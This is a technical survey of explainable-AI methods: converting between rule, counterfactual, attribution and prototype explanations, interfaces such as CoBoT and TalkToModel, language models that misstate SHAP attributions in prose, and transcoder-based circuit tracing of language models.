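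The results on real data were more mixed. When the black boxes were decision trees trained on credit-card and census data, the researchers found no exceptions to the new rules. On the census data, 87.0% of the rules from Anchors and 97.4% of those from the data-only method had exceptions. When the black boxes were neural networks, the genetic version's rules had exceptions in 9% of cases on credit-risk data and 16% on Yelp reviews. For the greedy version, the figures were 1% and 23%.

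These figures probably overstate the new method's advantage. Geng and colleagues used the same generator, GeCo, to build their rules and to look for exceptions to everyone's rules, so an exception that GeCo tends to miss could go undetected both times. For the decision trees, they could have checked each rule exactly by comparing leaves. Anchors is also designed only for high precision, so some exceptions to its rules are expected. Still, the gap on the census data is too large for these points to explain fully.

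The thresholds in the new rules are the applicant's values, not the black box's cutoffs. If the black box refuses everyone below 10 and the applicant's value is 3, the rule covers only people at 3 or below. For the applicant at (0.8, 0.6), the same procedure, extended to approvals, would produce the conditions "income at least 0.8 and savings at least 0.6" under all three lending rules. Meeting these conditions guarantees approval under the sum rule and the "both" rule, and refusal under the "exactly one" rule. The conversion adds the direction in which each figure matters but does not recover the bank's cutoffs.

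### What has to stay the same

Geng and colleagues' rules explain the decision the applicant received. A program can also extend a counterfactual into a rule about the decision she would receive instead. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, call counterfactuals partial because they leave out the conditions that must stay the same. They show that a program can find these conditions, but only by querying the model again. For yes/no features, the number of solver calls grows at most in proportion to the number of features.

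*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) develops a practical version. The method first finds a minimal set of features to change and an altered input that gets a different output. It then finds a sufficient reason for the new output, one that includes every changed feature. The other features in this reason form the "support", which the applicant must keep at their present values, while all remaining features can vary freely.

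They prove that such a reason always exists if the change is minimal. If a reason could leave out one of the changed features, the applicant could have left that feature alone and still got the new output, so the change wouldn't have been minimal.

Suppose the applicant's savings fall to 0.1. Under the sum rule, the bank refuses her, but only if her income stays the same, since an income of 0.95 would get her the loan, so income is the support. Under the both rule, the bank refuses her at any income, so the support is empty. The extended counterfactuals distinguish two policies that the sets of features could not, and the new information came from querying the model.

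Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that something like the support is sometimes unavoidable, because no method can always find a set of entirely new values that guarantees a different output whatever the other features are. The exactly-one rule is an example if each figure can only be high or low and both of hers are high. A low income alone doesn't guarantee approval, because her savings might be low too, and the bank refuses her if both are low. Any guarantee of approval therefore has to include one figure that stays high.

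Ignatiev and colleagues extracted extended counterfactuals for 3,755 predictions on 21 data sets. For tree ensembles, these changed two features on average, fixed about eight more and left 58% of the features free. For small neural networks, they also changed about two features but left only 22% free, even after an optional step that looked for a better altered input. About 12% of the neural network counterfactuals covered only the altered input itself. The guarantee is still valid for the neural networks, but it has about 21 conditions on average, which few applicants would read.

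They also computed sufficient reasons for altered inputs from DiCE, a popular counterfactual generator. For tree ensembles, the sufficient reason left out at least one of DiCE's changes in 22.6% of cases. An applicant who followed DiCE's advice in those cases would have made at least one unnecessary change.

### Attributions from counting explanations

A program can turn a list of explanations into attributions by counting how often each feature appears. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) studies the share of sufficient reasons that include a feature. The table gives this share and the equivalent share for contrastive explanations, both for the applicant with everything in her favour.

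| Feature | Points at stake | Share of sufficient reasons | Share of contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 5 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Clean record | 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Guarantor | 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Savings | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The two lists contain the same information, but counting the features in each gives different rankings. The job stands out in one list and ties with two other features in the other. Neither share is proportional to the points.

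Counting also hides which features work together. Another bank might have the reasons "job and record", "record and guarantor", and "job, guarantor and savings". The shares of sufficient reasons would be the same as in the table. But a job and a guarantor are enough for approval at the first bank and not at this one, so nobody can recover the reasons from the shares.

An exact conversion may also be impractical. The contrastive explanations determine the shares of sufficient reasons, but Yu and colleagues prove that calculating these shares is #P-hard even if every contrastive explanation has two features. So they approximate the shares by listing explanations until time runs out. At each step, the program picks a new minimal set of features that includes at least one from every sufficient reason found so far, and tests whether changing those features can alter the output. If it can, the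 set is a contrastive explanation. Otherwise, the remaining features guarantee the output, and the program shrinks them to a new sufficient reason.

For the applicant at (0.8, 0.6), counting sufficient reasons gives income and savings a share of 1 each under all three lending rules. Her SHAP values, however, are 0.35 and 0.15 under the sum rule, 0.375 each under the both rule, and −0.25 each under the exactly-one rule. The shares therefore can't be converted into SHAP values.

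### Attributions compared with counterfactuals

Attributions don't determine reasons, even for a linear score. Under the sum rule, the applicant's income contributes +0.3 and her savings +0.1, relative to someone at (0.5, 0.5). Her income doesn't guarantee approval if savings can fall to zero, but it does if the bank requires every customer to keep savings of at least 0.25, because her total then can't fall below 1.05. Her contributions are the same in both cases, so a program that converts them to reasons also needs the range of each feature.

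*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how feature attributions and counterfactuals can differ. A model outputs 1 if 0.45*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ is at least 0.5, and both features are 1. LIME and SHAP give *x*₁ much more importance because of its larger weight. But lowering *x*₂ to 0.49 changes the output, as does lowering *x*₁ to 0.88. The larger weight means that a smaller change in *x*₁ is enough, but *x*₂ still matters.

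They then measured how often this matters, using 200 predictions from each of three data sets on income and credit. For each of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, they ran two tests with a counterfactual generator:

- Necessity: the generator may change only this feature. The score is the share of the requested counterfactuals that it finds.
- Sufficiency: the generator may change everything except this feature. The score is the drop in its success rate compared with changing all the features.

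On German credit data, no top-ranked feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the 17 features outside the top three altered the prediction almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero on the German credit and census data. On Lending Club data, LIME ranked the loan grade first for 98% of predictions, but when DiCE generated the counterfactuals, even the top feature's sufficiency stayed below 20%.

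The necessity scores partly reflect the design of the test. Mothilal and colleagues asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per prediction, but a yes/no feature has only one other value, so its score can't exceed 1/8 when eight are required. Seventeen features also have far more combinations of values than one feature does. The low sufficiency scores are unsurprising, since a single feature rarely guarantees an output. In the 2026 experiments on tree ensembles, sufficient reasons averaged nine features.

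They also tried the opposite conversion, scoring each feature by how often counterfactuals changed it. On German credit data, the scores from DiCE had a correlation below 0.25 with those from LIME and SHAP. In 98% of predictions, DiCE's two highest-scoring features were ones that LIME ranked 13th and 18th out of 20. But DiCE's scores also disagreed with those from a second counterfactual generator, so part of the disagreement with LIME and SHAP comes from how each generator chooses its changes rather than from a general contrast between attributions and counterfactuals.

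SHAP and contrastive explanations partly overlap. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues compared them using a classifier that separated real from computer-generated images of digits. For each image, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations, about 60 of 784, and the same number of SHAP's top pixels. The two lists shared 40% of their pixels, while two random lists of that length would share about 8%. SHAP's top features are therefore a reasonable place to start looking for a counterfactual, but a program still has to test each candidate.

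### Between trees and rules

Converting a whole surrogate into another class requires the new surrogate to match the old one on every input. A decision tree converts exactly into a set of rules, one for each path from the root to a leaf, though some conditions in the rules may be redundant.

Rules that settle every case can also be rewritten as a tree, but the tree may be enormous. Suppose a bank has ten pairs of conditions and approves anyone who meets both conditions in at least one pair. Ten short rules describe this policy. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to meet exactly one condition in each pair, and the bank refuses applicants in all of them.

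No two of these combinations can share a leaf. Any two differ on both conditions of some pair, so a path that led both to the same leaf couldn't test either condition. That leaf would then also contain someone who meets both conditions and should get the loan. The tree therefore needs at least 1,024 leaves for refusals alone.

The number of rules grows because of the hitting-set relation. To guarantee a refusal, a rule must make at least one condition fail in every approval rule. Here each of the ten approval rules has two conditions, so there are 1,024 minimal refusal rules. The conversion loses no information, but the resulting surrogate is no longer readable.

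### Between prototypes and linear formulas

Two prototypes can be converted exactly into a linear formula. Let *p* be the approved prototype and *q* the refused one, and let *x*·*p* mean multiplying the matching features of *x* and *p* and adding the results. With straight-line distance, the boundary consists of the points equally far from both:

|*x* − *p*|² = |*x* − *q*|²

|*x*|² − 2*x*·*p* + |*p*|² = |*x*|² − 2*x*·*q* + |*q*|²

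2*x*·(*p* − *q*) = |*p*|² − |*q*|²

The squared term |*x*|² cancels, so the boundary is a straight line, or a flat surface with more than two features. For the prototypes (0.75, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.25), the difference *p* − *q* is (0.5, 0.5) and the right-hand side is 1.125 − 0.125 = 1, so the boundary is income + savings = 1, which is the sum rule.

The conversion also gives weights, because the squared distance to *q* minus the squared distance to *p* is a linear score, positive on the approved side. For the applicant at (0.8, 0.6), this score is 0.425 − 0.025 = 0.4, the same as her score under the sum rule. The weights depend on how distance is measured as well as on the prototypes, so multiplying the savings scale by ten makes the weight on savings 100 times as large.

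The reverse conversion has infinitely many answers. For any point *m* on the line income + savings = 1 and any positive number *t*, the prototypes *m* + *t*(1, 1) and *m* − *t*(1, 1) give the same boundary. One such pair is an approved customer at (0.9, 0.6) and a refused one at (0.4, 0.1). All the pairs lead to the same decisions, but they show a user very different typical customers.

If the prototypes must be real customers, an exact pair may not exist, because the two must be mirror images of each other across the boundary. With three or more prototypes, the boundary can consist of pieces of several lines, as it does for the "both" rule, so a single linear formula may only approximate it.

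A nearest counterfactual can also determine a linear boundary if the recipient knows that the black box is linear, because the shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle. Under the sum rule, the applicant's nearest refusal is just past (0.6, 0.4), so the boundary passes through that point at right angles to her route, which again gives income + savings = 1. Under the both rule, her nearest refusal is just past (0.8, 0.5). Because this black box isn't linear, the same reasoning would lead her to conclude wrongly that only savings matter.

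Trees and prototypes are harder to convert into each other. A finite tree of thresholds can't reproduce the diagonal boundary between the two prototypes above. Prototypes can reproduce any such tree if the designer invents cases just on either side of every threshold, in every combination. With one threshold on each of ten features, that takes 1,024 prototypes, all of them borderline cases. A few typical customers would be easier to understand but would usually only approximate the tree.

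### Table of conversions

In the table, "exact" means the starting form determines the result, "lossy" means the result is only an approximation or leaves something out, and "new queries" means the conversion requires running the model again. Trees, rule sets and prototypes are complete surrogates here, and each set of prototypes includes its distance measure. The results for these forms apply only to the surrogate.

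| First form | Second form | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Rules | Exact | Exact if the rules settle every case, but the tree may be exponentially larger |
| Tree or rules | Prototypes | Lossy with a few typical cases | Lossy if a boundary is diagonal |
| Tree, rules or prototypes | Counterfactual | Exact | New queries |
| Tree, rules or prototypes | Attributions | Exact once the method and baseline are fixed | New queries |
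| Two prototypes | Linear formula | Exact | Exact for decisions, but the original pair is lost |
| All sufficient reasons | All contrastive explanations | Exact | Exact |
| All sufficient reasons | Attributions by counting | Exact | New queries, since different reasons can give the same shares |
| One counterfactual | Rule that guarantees an output | New queries | New queries, since the rule doesn't show where the output changes |
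| Several counterfactuals | Attributions by counting | Lossy: the new values disappear | New queries |

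## Can an interface give users explanations other than the surrogate's own?

Most users won't convert an explanation into another form themselves, so they depend on an interface to do it. The interface can convert what the surrogate already contains, query the black box again for new facts, or reword an existing explanation.

### A theory that any interface can use

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, the source of the abalone example, proposes keeping the surrogate separate from the interfaces that draw on it. Müller and colleagues base the proposal on constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory has to agree with everything people observe but needn't be true about what they can't observe. A theory of a black box therefore includes no claims about the system's hidden reasoning. It has five components: the record (which they call the observation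 base), the hypothesis class, the surrogate, the algorithms that build and revise the surrogate, and documentation that lets an outsider audit and maintain all of this.

A plain list of the recorded cases would meet the requirement that the surrogate agree with every one of them, so it matters more how much the surrogate compresses the record and how well it handles new cases. Müller and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, also required good predictions on unseen cases, but the 2026 version drops that requirement.

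Interfaces aren't among the five components because nobody can foresee every question. The theory only has to contain the information and documentation that others need to write interfaces later. An interface can change the surrogate only through the documented update procedure. It should, where possible, let users trace an answer to the observations behind it. If two interfaces then give conflicting answers, an auditor can look for the cause in one shared source.

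### How CoBoT builds its boxes

The surrogate in the abalone example comes from CoBoT, short for Constructive Box Theoriser. The algorithm processes one observation at a time:

1. Ask the black box for the input's class.
2. Run LIME for that class and select the *k* features with the highest positive scores, or fewer if fewer are positive. At first, *k* is 3.
3. Look up the system of boxes for exactly this set of features. If there isn't one, start it with a box that holds only the new input.
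4. If the system exists but none of its boxes contains the input, give the input its own box and try to merge it with the others.
5. If a box contains the input but has a different class, dissolve the box, give each recorded input in it a box of its own, and merge again.

To merge boxes, CoBoT joins the two closest boxes of the same class, and undoes the join if the result overlaps another box. It repeats this until no more joins are possible. If two inputs match on every selected feature but have different classes, no box can separate them, so CoBoT raises *k* by one and rebuilds the surrogate from the record.

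Suppose LIME selects both features for every applicant under the sum rule. The bank approves applicants at (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), and CoBoT merges these two cases into a box where income and savings each run from 0.2 to 0.9. The applicant at (0.8, 0.6) falls inside the box, and the bank approves her too. The box matches all three decisions, but it also covers applicants at (0.2, 0.2), whom the bank would refuse.

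Next, the bank refuses someone at (0.3, 0.3), who is also in the box. CoBoT dissolves the box and merges the applicant with the nearest approved case, (0.9, 0.2). Her new box covers incomes from 0.8 to 0.9 and savings from 0.2 to 0.6. Extending it to the case at (0.2, 0.9) would also take in the refused person, so the case at (0.2, 0.9) keeps its own box.

The explanation given to her has changed, although she and the bank's policy have stayed the same. An auditor could find the reason in the record of updates. But if she had seen only the first box, she would have had no warning that it was wrong about people with low income and low savings.

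### What the abalone boxes contain

Müller and colleagues ran CoBoT on 4,177 abalone, of which 187 (4.5%) triggered an update. The final surrogate is a very compact summary, with 20 boxes across 16 feature sets, and *k* never rose above 3.

However, to place an animal, CoBoT needs not only the boxes but also the network's output and a LIME run, which here involves 5,000 altered inputs. The surrogate alone therefore can't predict the network's output for a new animal. LIME also scores the features for the class that the network has already predicted, so the selected features can reveal the class before CoBoT checks any box.

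This probably happens often. With 20 boxes in 16 feature sets, at most four sets can have more than one box, so at least 12 have exactly one. Each box has only one class, so all the recorded animals within each of those sets got the same output. The limits of such a box are the smallest and largest values recorded, so a worker shouldn't infer that an animal heavier than those recorded would get a different output.

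The 2025 experiments show a similar pattern. Müller and colleagues built surrogates from 1,671 abalone and tested them on 626 others. A test case counted as a success if it fell in a box whose class matched the network's, so the figures measure how often an explanation was available.

| Most features per box (*k*) | Successes | Feature sets | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 6 | 74 |
| 4 | 98% | 12 | 13 |
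| 6 | 96% | 16 | 17 |

When *k* was 4 or 6, nearly every feature set had a single box, so the results depended mostly on LIME's choice of features. When *k* was 2, the boxes had more to separate and succeeded less often.

LIME can also fail to select any features. On breast-cancer data, it gave no feature a positive score in 56% of cases, and CoBoT succeeded on only 47% of the test cases. The 2026 version rejects observations whose scores are all negative. On data like these, a surrogate could match every observation left in the record after more than half had been removed. This wasn't a problem for the abalone data, where the surrogate covers all the available animals.

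### Three ways to query the boxes

Müller and colleagues provide three example interfaces. For the question "why this output?", the local interface returns the box that contains the animal. The 2025 version returned "Not Covered" for an animal outside every box. The new version updates the surrogate before answering. This lets it explain more cases, but the answer may be a box that holds only that animal, which explains the animal's class by its own measurements. "Not Covered" would arguably be more useful to the worker, because it shows that the surrogate has no relevant data.

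The contrastive interface returns the animal's box and the nearest box of another class in the same system. In the lending example, it would contrast the applicant at (0.8, 0.6) with the person refused at (0.3, 0.3). The bank does refuse people there, but it would also refuse someone just past (0.6, 0.4), which is about half as far from her, so the contrast is a poor guide to how far her values could fall before the bank refused her.

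For at least 12 of the 16 abalone feature sets, there is no box of another class to return. The published algorithm then searches an empty set for the closest box, with no instruction for this case. Updating the surrogate wouldn't help, because the animal is already in a correct box. Müller and colleagues don't report how many animals this affects. One feature set covers a large share of the animals and has boxes of two classes, so the interface can answer some contrastive questions.

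Searching the other feature sets for a contrast wouldn't fully solve the problem. A box from another feature set applies only to animals for which LIME selects those features, and changing an animal's measurements can change which features LIME selects. Even a contrast from the same system can fail, because the animal's other measurements may keep the network's output the same. The interface could check a contrast by running the network on the altered animal.

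The global interface draws a map of all the recorded animals, with similar ones close together. Colours show the feature sets and marker shapes show the classes, so a developer can see which measurements are important in LIME's explanation of each animal. The interface uses only the record, without new queries.

### Do boxes confine an interface to rules?

Müller and colleagues accept that boxes favour rule-based explanations but argue that interfaces can still produce other kinds. Their examples only partly support this. Two of the three interfaces return boxes. The map isn't a rule, and neither are the recorded animals that another suggested interface would return as examples, but both take their content from the record. An interface could also report the LIME scores as feature attributions, but these too would come from the record. The theory supports several forms of explanation mainly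 because it stores more than boxes.

An interface could try to compute new attributions from the boxes, such as SHAP values for the surrogate. This would require the surrogate's output on many altered inputs, and CoBoT needs the network's output to place each one in a box. Computing SHAP values for the network itself would be simpler.

Müller and colleagues leave linear and prototype surrogates to future work, so it is unknown whether the same scheme would work well with another hypothesis class. They also report no user study, so their evidence shows that an interface can extract these answers but not that a farm worker or an auditor would understand them.

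### Letting the user specify the answer

For designing interfaces, they recommend earlier work by Naik and Turán, *Explanation from Specification* (2020). Naik and Turán propose that users first specify what would count as a relevant answer. The designer then builds a program that gives such answers, or shows that this is impossible because the information is missing or the computation is too hard. Designers usually pick a familiar readable model instead, and users get whatever explanations it offers.

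The idea comes from van Fraassen's theory of explanation, in which a why-question has a fact to explain, a set of alternatives, and a relevance relation, which specifies what kind of reason the person wants. The answer to "Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?" depends on whether the applicant wants the cause or a remedy.

Suppose someone at (0.8, 0.1) is refused under the both rule and only wants to know how much more she would have to save. If extra savings never count against anyone, a program can find the answer without a surrogate by querying the black box and repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds. After about ten queries, it finds that she needs roughly 0.4 more. If someone at (0.1, 0.8) asks the same question, the program finds that even savings of 1 aren't enough, so no increase in savings would change the decision.

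Naik and Turán discuss two applications, one of which is forensic work. Investigators may want arguments for a conclusion instead of the probability calculations of a Bayesian network (a diagram of how uncertain facts depend on one another). Other researchers had already built an algorithm that produces such arguments efficiently for some networks. But its formal standard for accepting an argument doesn't match people's judgements particularly well, so the standard would need more work.

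The second application is to neural networks that classify molecules. Chemists have languages for describing molecular patterns, and could use them to specify which patterns they would accept as an explanation. Naik and Turán tried a simplified version with abstract graphs, which are points joined by links. The network had to recognise graphs in which some central point is within two links of every other point. A natural explanation is a set of short paths from that centre, and they adapted an existing method to extract such a set from a graph with ten points. They show only this example, so it isn't clear how reliable the method is.

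Their proposal shifts much of the difficulty to writing the specification, as they acknowledge. They expect it to suit science, medicine and forensics, where experts have at least a rough idea of what they would accept. Formulas in ExplAIner, the query language for explanations, are one precise way to write a specification, but few loan applicants could use them.

### Asking questions in ordinary language

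An interface can also translate questions from ordinary language into a formal one. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that does this in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into operations such as "filter", "change" and "predict". The system only allows output that follows its grammar.
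2. The system carries out the operations. For a what-if question, it changes the data and runs the black box again. For a question about importance, it runs KernelSHAP and four versions of LIME, then picks the one whose top features affect the prediction most when it perturbs them.
3. It inserts the results into prewritten sentences.

In one conversation, a user asks how raising body mass index by 10 would affect the predictions for patients over 30. TalkToModel runs the black box on the altered data and reports that the share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. This is new information about the black box, but it may not be true of the patients, because changing a number in the data is different from a patient gaining weight.

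TalkToModel doesn't need a surrogate of fixed form, and its grammar can express 30 of the 31 typical questions in a list based on interviews with AI product designers. Its weak point is translating users' questions into operations. The best language model produced exactly the right operations for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the data set. For questions that combined operations in a way that wasn't in the training data, this fell to between 24% and 51%. When the system mistranslates a question, it can give a correct answer to a question the user didn't ask. The prewritten sentences help users notice such errors because they repeat the group and the change that the system used.

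The user study compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, most with no machine-learning experience, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each person answered five questions about a diabetes model with each tool, and could mark a question as impossible to determine.

| Result | Healthcare workers: dashboard, TalkToModel | Professionals: dashboard, TalkToModel |
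|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7%, 86.2% | 73.8%, 93.9% |
| Correct, among those answered | 66.1%, 91.8% | 62.5%, 100% |
| Correct, among all questions | 49%, 79% | 46%, 94% |

In this small study, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Part of the gain came from easier navigation, since nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions that required participants to find the right tab and settings. The study tested whether people could get answers from each tool, not whether the feature attributions were faithful to the black box.

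Other systems answer from existing material. In *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) built one that organises documents and the output of explanation methods so that users can explore them by asking questions. They tested it with over 60 participants on a credit model and a heart-disease model, comparing it with a static page containing a large amount of information and with a version limited to "how" and "why" questions. Answering a wider range of questions could significantly improve how well people reached their goals. This kind of interface can add background that no surrogate contains, such as how a credit score works, but it doesn't test anything new about the black box.

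Better access to explanations can also make people trust a system too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) found that users of a conversational interface understood the AI system better and trusted it more than users of a dashboard. Both groups relied on the system too much, and conversations powered by large language models made this worse. He and Aishwarya suspect that the interfaces gave users an illusion of understanding.

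### Language models that rewrite attributions

Unlike TalkToModel's prewritten sentences, free text can turn a positive attribution into a negative one. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens measured how often this happens in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026). They trained random forests on data about loans, employee turnover, school results and the bar exam, and chose 100 unfavourable decisions from each data set. Five language models explained every decision in prose. Each prompt contained the person's data, typical values for accepted people, and the three features with the largest SHAP values.

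Another language model extracted the claims from each text so that the researchers could compare them with the originals. In a manual check of 100 texts, 94 extractions were entirely correct. The table shows how often the five models got each feature's value, direction of influence and rank right.

| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
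| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

These per-feature rates imply that between 1.4% and 4.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts reversed at least one direction, depending on whether the errors fell in the same texts. For GPT-4o mini, at least 29% of texts did. The more expensive models were more faithful, so newer and stronger ones may do even better.

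In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the employee data, having 1 to 5 years of experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, writing that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment". Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors plausible falsehoods. They are especially harmful because they tend to affect features with surprising effects, where people most need an explanation.

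The errors also affected women more than men. GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature's effect right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men, because more women than men had 1 to 5 years of experience. The errors arose when the model turned the SHAP values into prose, so the values themselves weren't the cause.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports a similar failure with a small language model of 2.7 billion parameters. Pratama and Tseng combined SHAP and LIME scores for a credit model, then gave the language model the top four features and the direction of each one's effect. In one audited case, the generated text reversed the direction of three features. This is a single case with a weak language model, so it doesn't establish an error rate.

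They link the failure to unstable attributions. For income, the most common direction applied to only 53% of applicants. SHAP compares people with an average, so those above and below it may well get opposite signs, and the variation isn't necessarily a fault in the attributions. But because the direction varies, a language model can't infer it from the feature's name and has to use the number in the prompt.

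### Putting rules into words

Language models seem to handle rules more reliably. *VERBA* (2025) tested how well they could describe differences between classifiers, with and without information about the classifiers' internals. Adding a decision tree's tests and splits improved the descriptions on every data set, and accuracy exceeded 0.9 in some cases. The internals of a neural network or of logistic regression, which is a linear model, helped only slightly. One likely reason is that each path through a tree is already close to a sentence, whereas weights have to be combined with the person's data before they explain anything.

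*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related result for software agents that choose a sequence of actions. Language models invented far fewer details in their explanations when the prompt contained a path from a decision tree than when it contained other descriptions of the agent's behaviour. But explanations with fewer invented details didn't reliably lead to better predictions of the agent's next action, so users can't tell whether an explanation contains invented details from how useful it is for prediction.

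Long rules can still be hard to describe. In *Rule2Text* (2025), language models explained logical rules about databases of linked facts. The models rarely invented or omitted anything, but did better on the shortest rules.

None of these studies gave the same language model both rules and attributions for the same decisions, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the form. They do suggest that a surrogate's structure still matters when a language model writes the final explanation.

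### Which interfaces query the black box again

The table separates interfaces that obtain new outputs from those that rearrange or reword existing information.

| Interface | New queries to the black box? | How it produces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CoBoT, local | Yes, to find the right box | Reads off the box |
| CoBoT, contrastive | Yes, to find the right box, but not to test the contrast | Selects a second box |
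| CoBoT, global | No | Converts the record into a map |
| Explanation from specification | Depends on the program | Depends on the specification |
| TalkToModel | Yes, for predictions, what-if questions and attributions | Inserts results into fixed sentences |
| Sovrano and Vitali's system | No | Selects existing text and adds background |
| Language model given attributions or rules | No | Rephrases them |

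Rephrased text needs to be checked because it can misrepresent a correct explanation. Pratama and Tseng's prompt forbade numerals and limited the model to a few features, but they conclude that such instructions aren't enough without a check on the finished text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes one way to do this. One program extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text and compares them with the SHAP table. Another turns any mismatches into instructions for a corrected version.

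This check would catch a reversed direction, but it can't detect errors in the SHAP values. It also covers only claims that have an entry in the table. The claim that experience shows commitment has no entry, because SHAP values don't explain why a feature matters. A program could change the experience value and query the black box to test whether experience affects the output, but queries can't show that commitment was the reason.

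## Do surrogates of a language model's internals restrict explanation in the same way?

A surrogate can imitate a network's internal calculations as well as its outputs, and researchers use such surrogates to study language models. Fitting one requires access to the network itself, which a developer has but a loan applicant doesn't.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the activation vector, which each layer updates. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token separately.

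A language model's activations are hard to read because a single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) states that the usual surrogates assume every activation vector is a sum of a few such directions.

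### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a surrogate for an activation vector *x*. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write it as two steps:

*z* = *g*(*W*ᵀ*x* + *b*₁), then *x̂* = *Dz* + *b*₂

The first step turns *x* into a longer list *z* of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. Researchers call these numbers features or latents ("latents" avoids confusion with input features such as income). Each column of *D* is a fixed direction. The second step multiplies each latent by its direction and adds up the results to get *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the total, over many activation vectors, of

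|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λR*(*z*),

where *R* penalises active latents, often by adding them up, and *λ* sets how much this matters. The hypothesis class is therefore sparse sums of fixed directions, and its language bias favours concepts that one direction can express. To label a latent, researchers look at the texts that activate it most.

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with sparse autoencoders. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that an autoencoder describes what the activations contain, while a transcoder describes how a layer computes its output. A transcoder can therefore predict the right output using a different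 method from the layer's.

### A replacement for the whole model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then built a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for every MLP.

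The largest replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test left out the easiest cases, using only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. A next-token prediction also has thousands of possible values, so this 50% isn't comparable with 50% fidelity on a yes/no loan decision. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but errors compound because each layer receives slightly wrong output from the one before. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7%.

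Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to study a single prompt. They record the transcoder's error at every layer and token and add it back as an "error node". They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the scaling factors used to normalise activations at their values for that prompt. The local replacement then matches the original model exactly on that prompt.

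This exact match doesn't measure how good the latents are. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the error nodes would contain everything. A better measure is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens instead of from error nodes. In one example, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

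The result is an attribution graph, which shows how much each latent contributed to later latents and to the output. With attention fixed, these contributions add up as they do in a linear surrogate. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. A latent for "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9" led to latents for "ends in 5", and these combined with "about 92" to give 95.

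A model needs latents for particular pairs of numbers, such as 6 plus 9, because no latent can detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Whether a latent is active depends on a weighted sum of its inputs, so a latent that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. A linear surrogate fails on the exactly-one rule for the same reason. The restriction does little harm here, because the model's own neurons have a similar one and probably need intermediate steps too.

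### What the first version could not explain

The graphs couldn't explain the attention patterns because these were held fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph showed only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", not why the model attended to it. On a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the answer "B" came from the token "B", but not how the model identified B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like these.

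The graphs also leave out inactive latents by default, so they are better at explaining why the model produced an output than why it didn't produce a different one. In Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress latents for "can't answer". To find out why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" latents could have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about him with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

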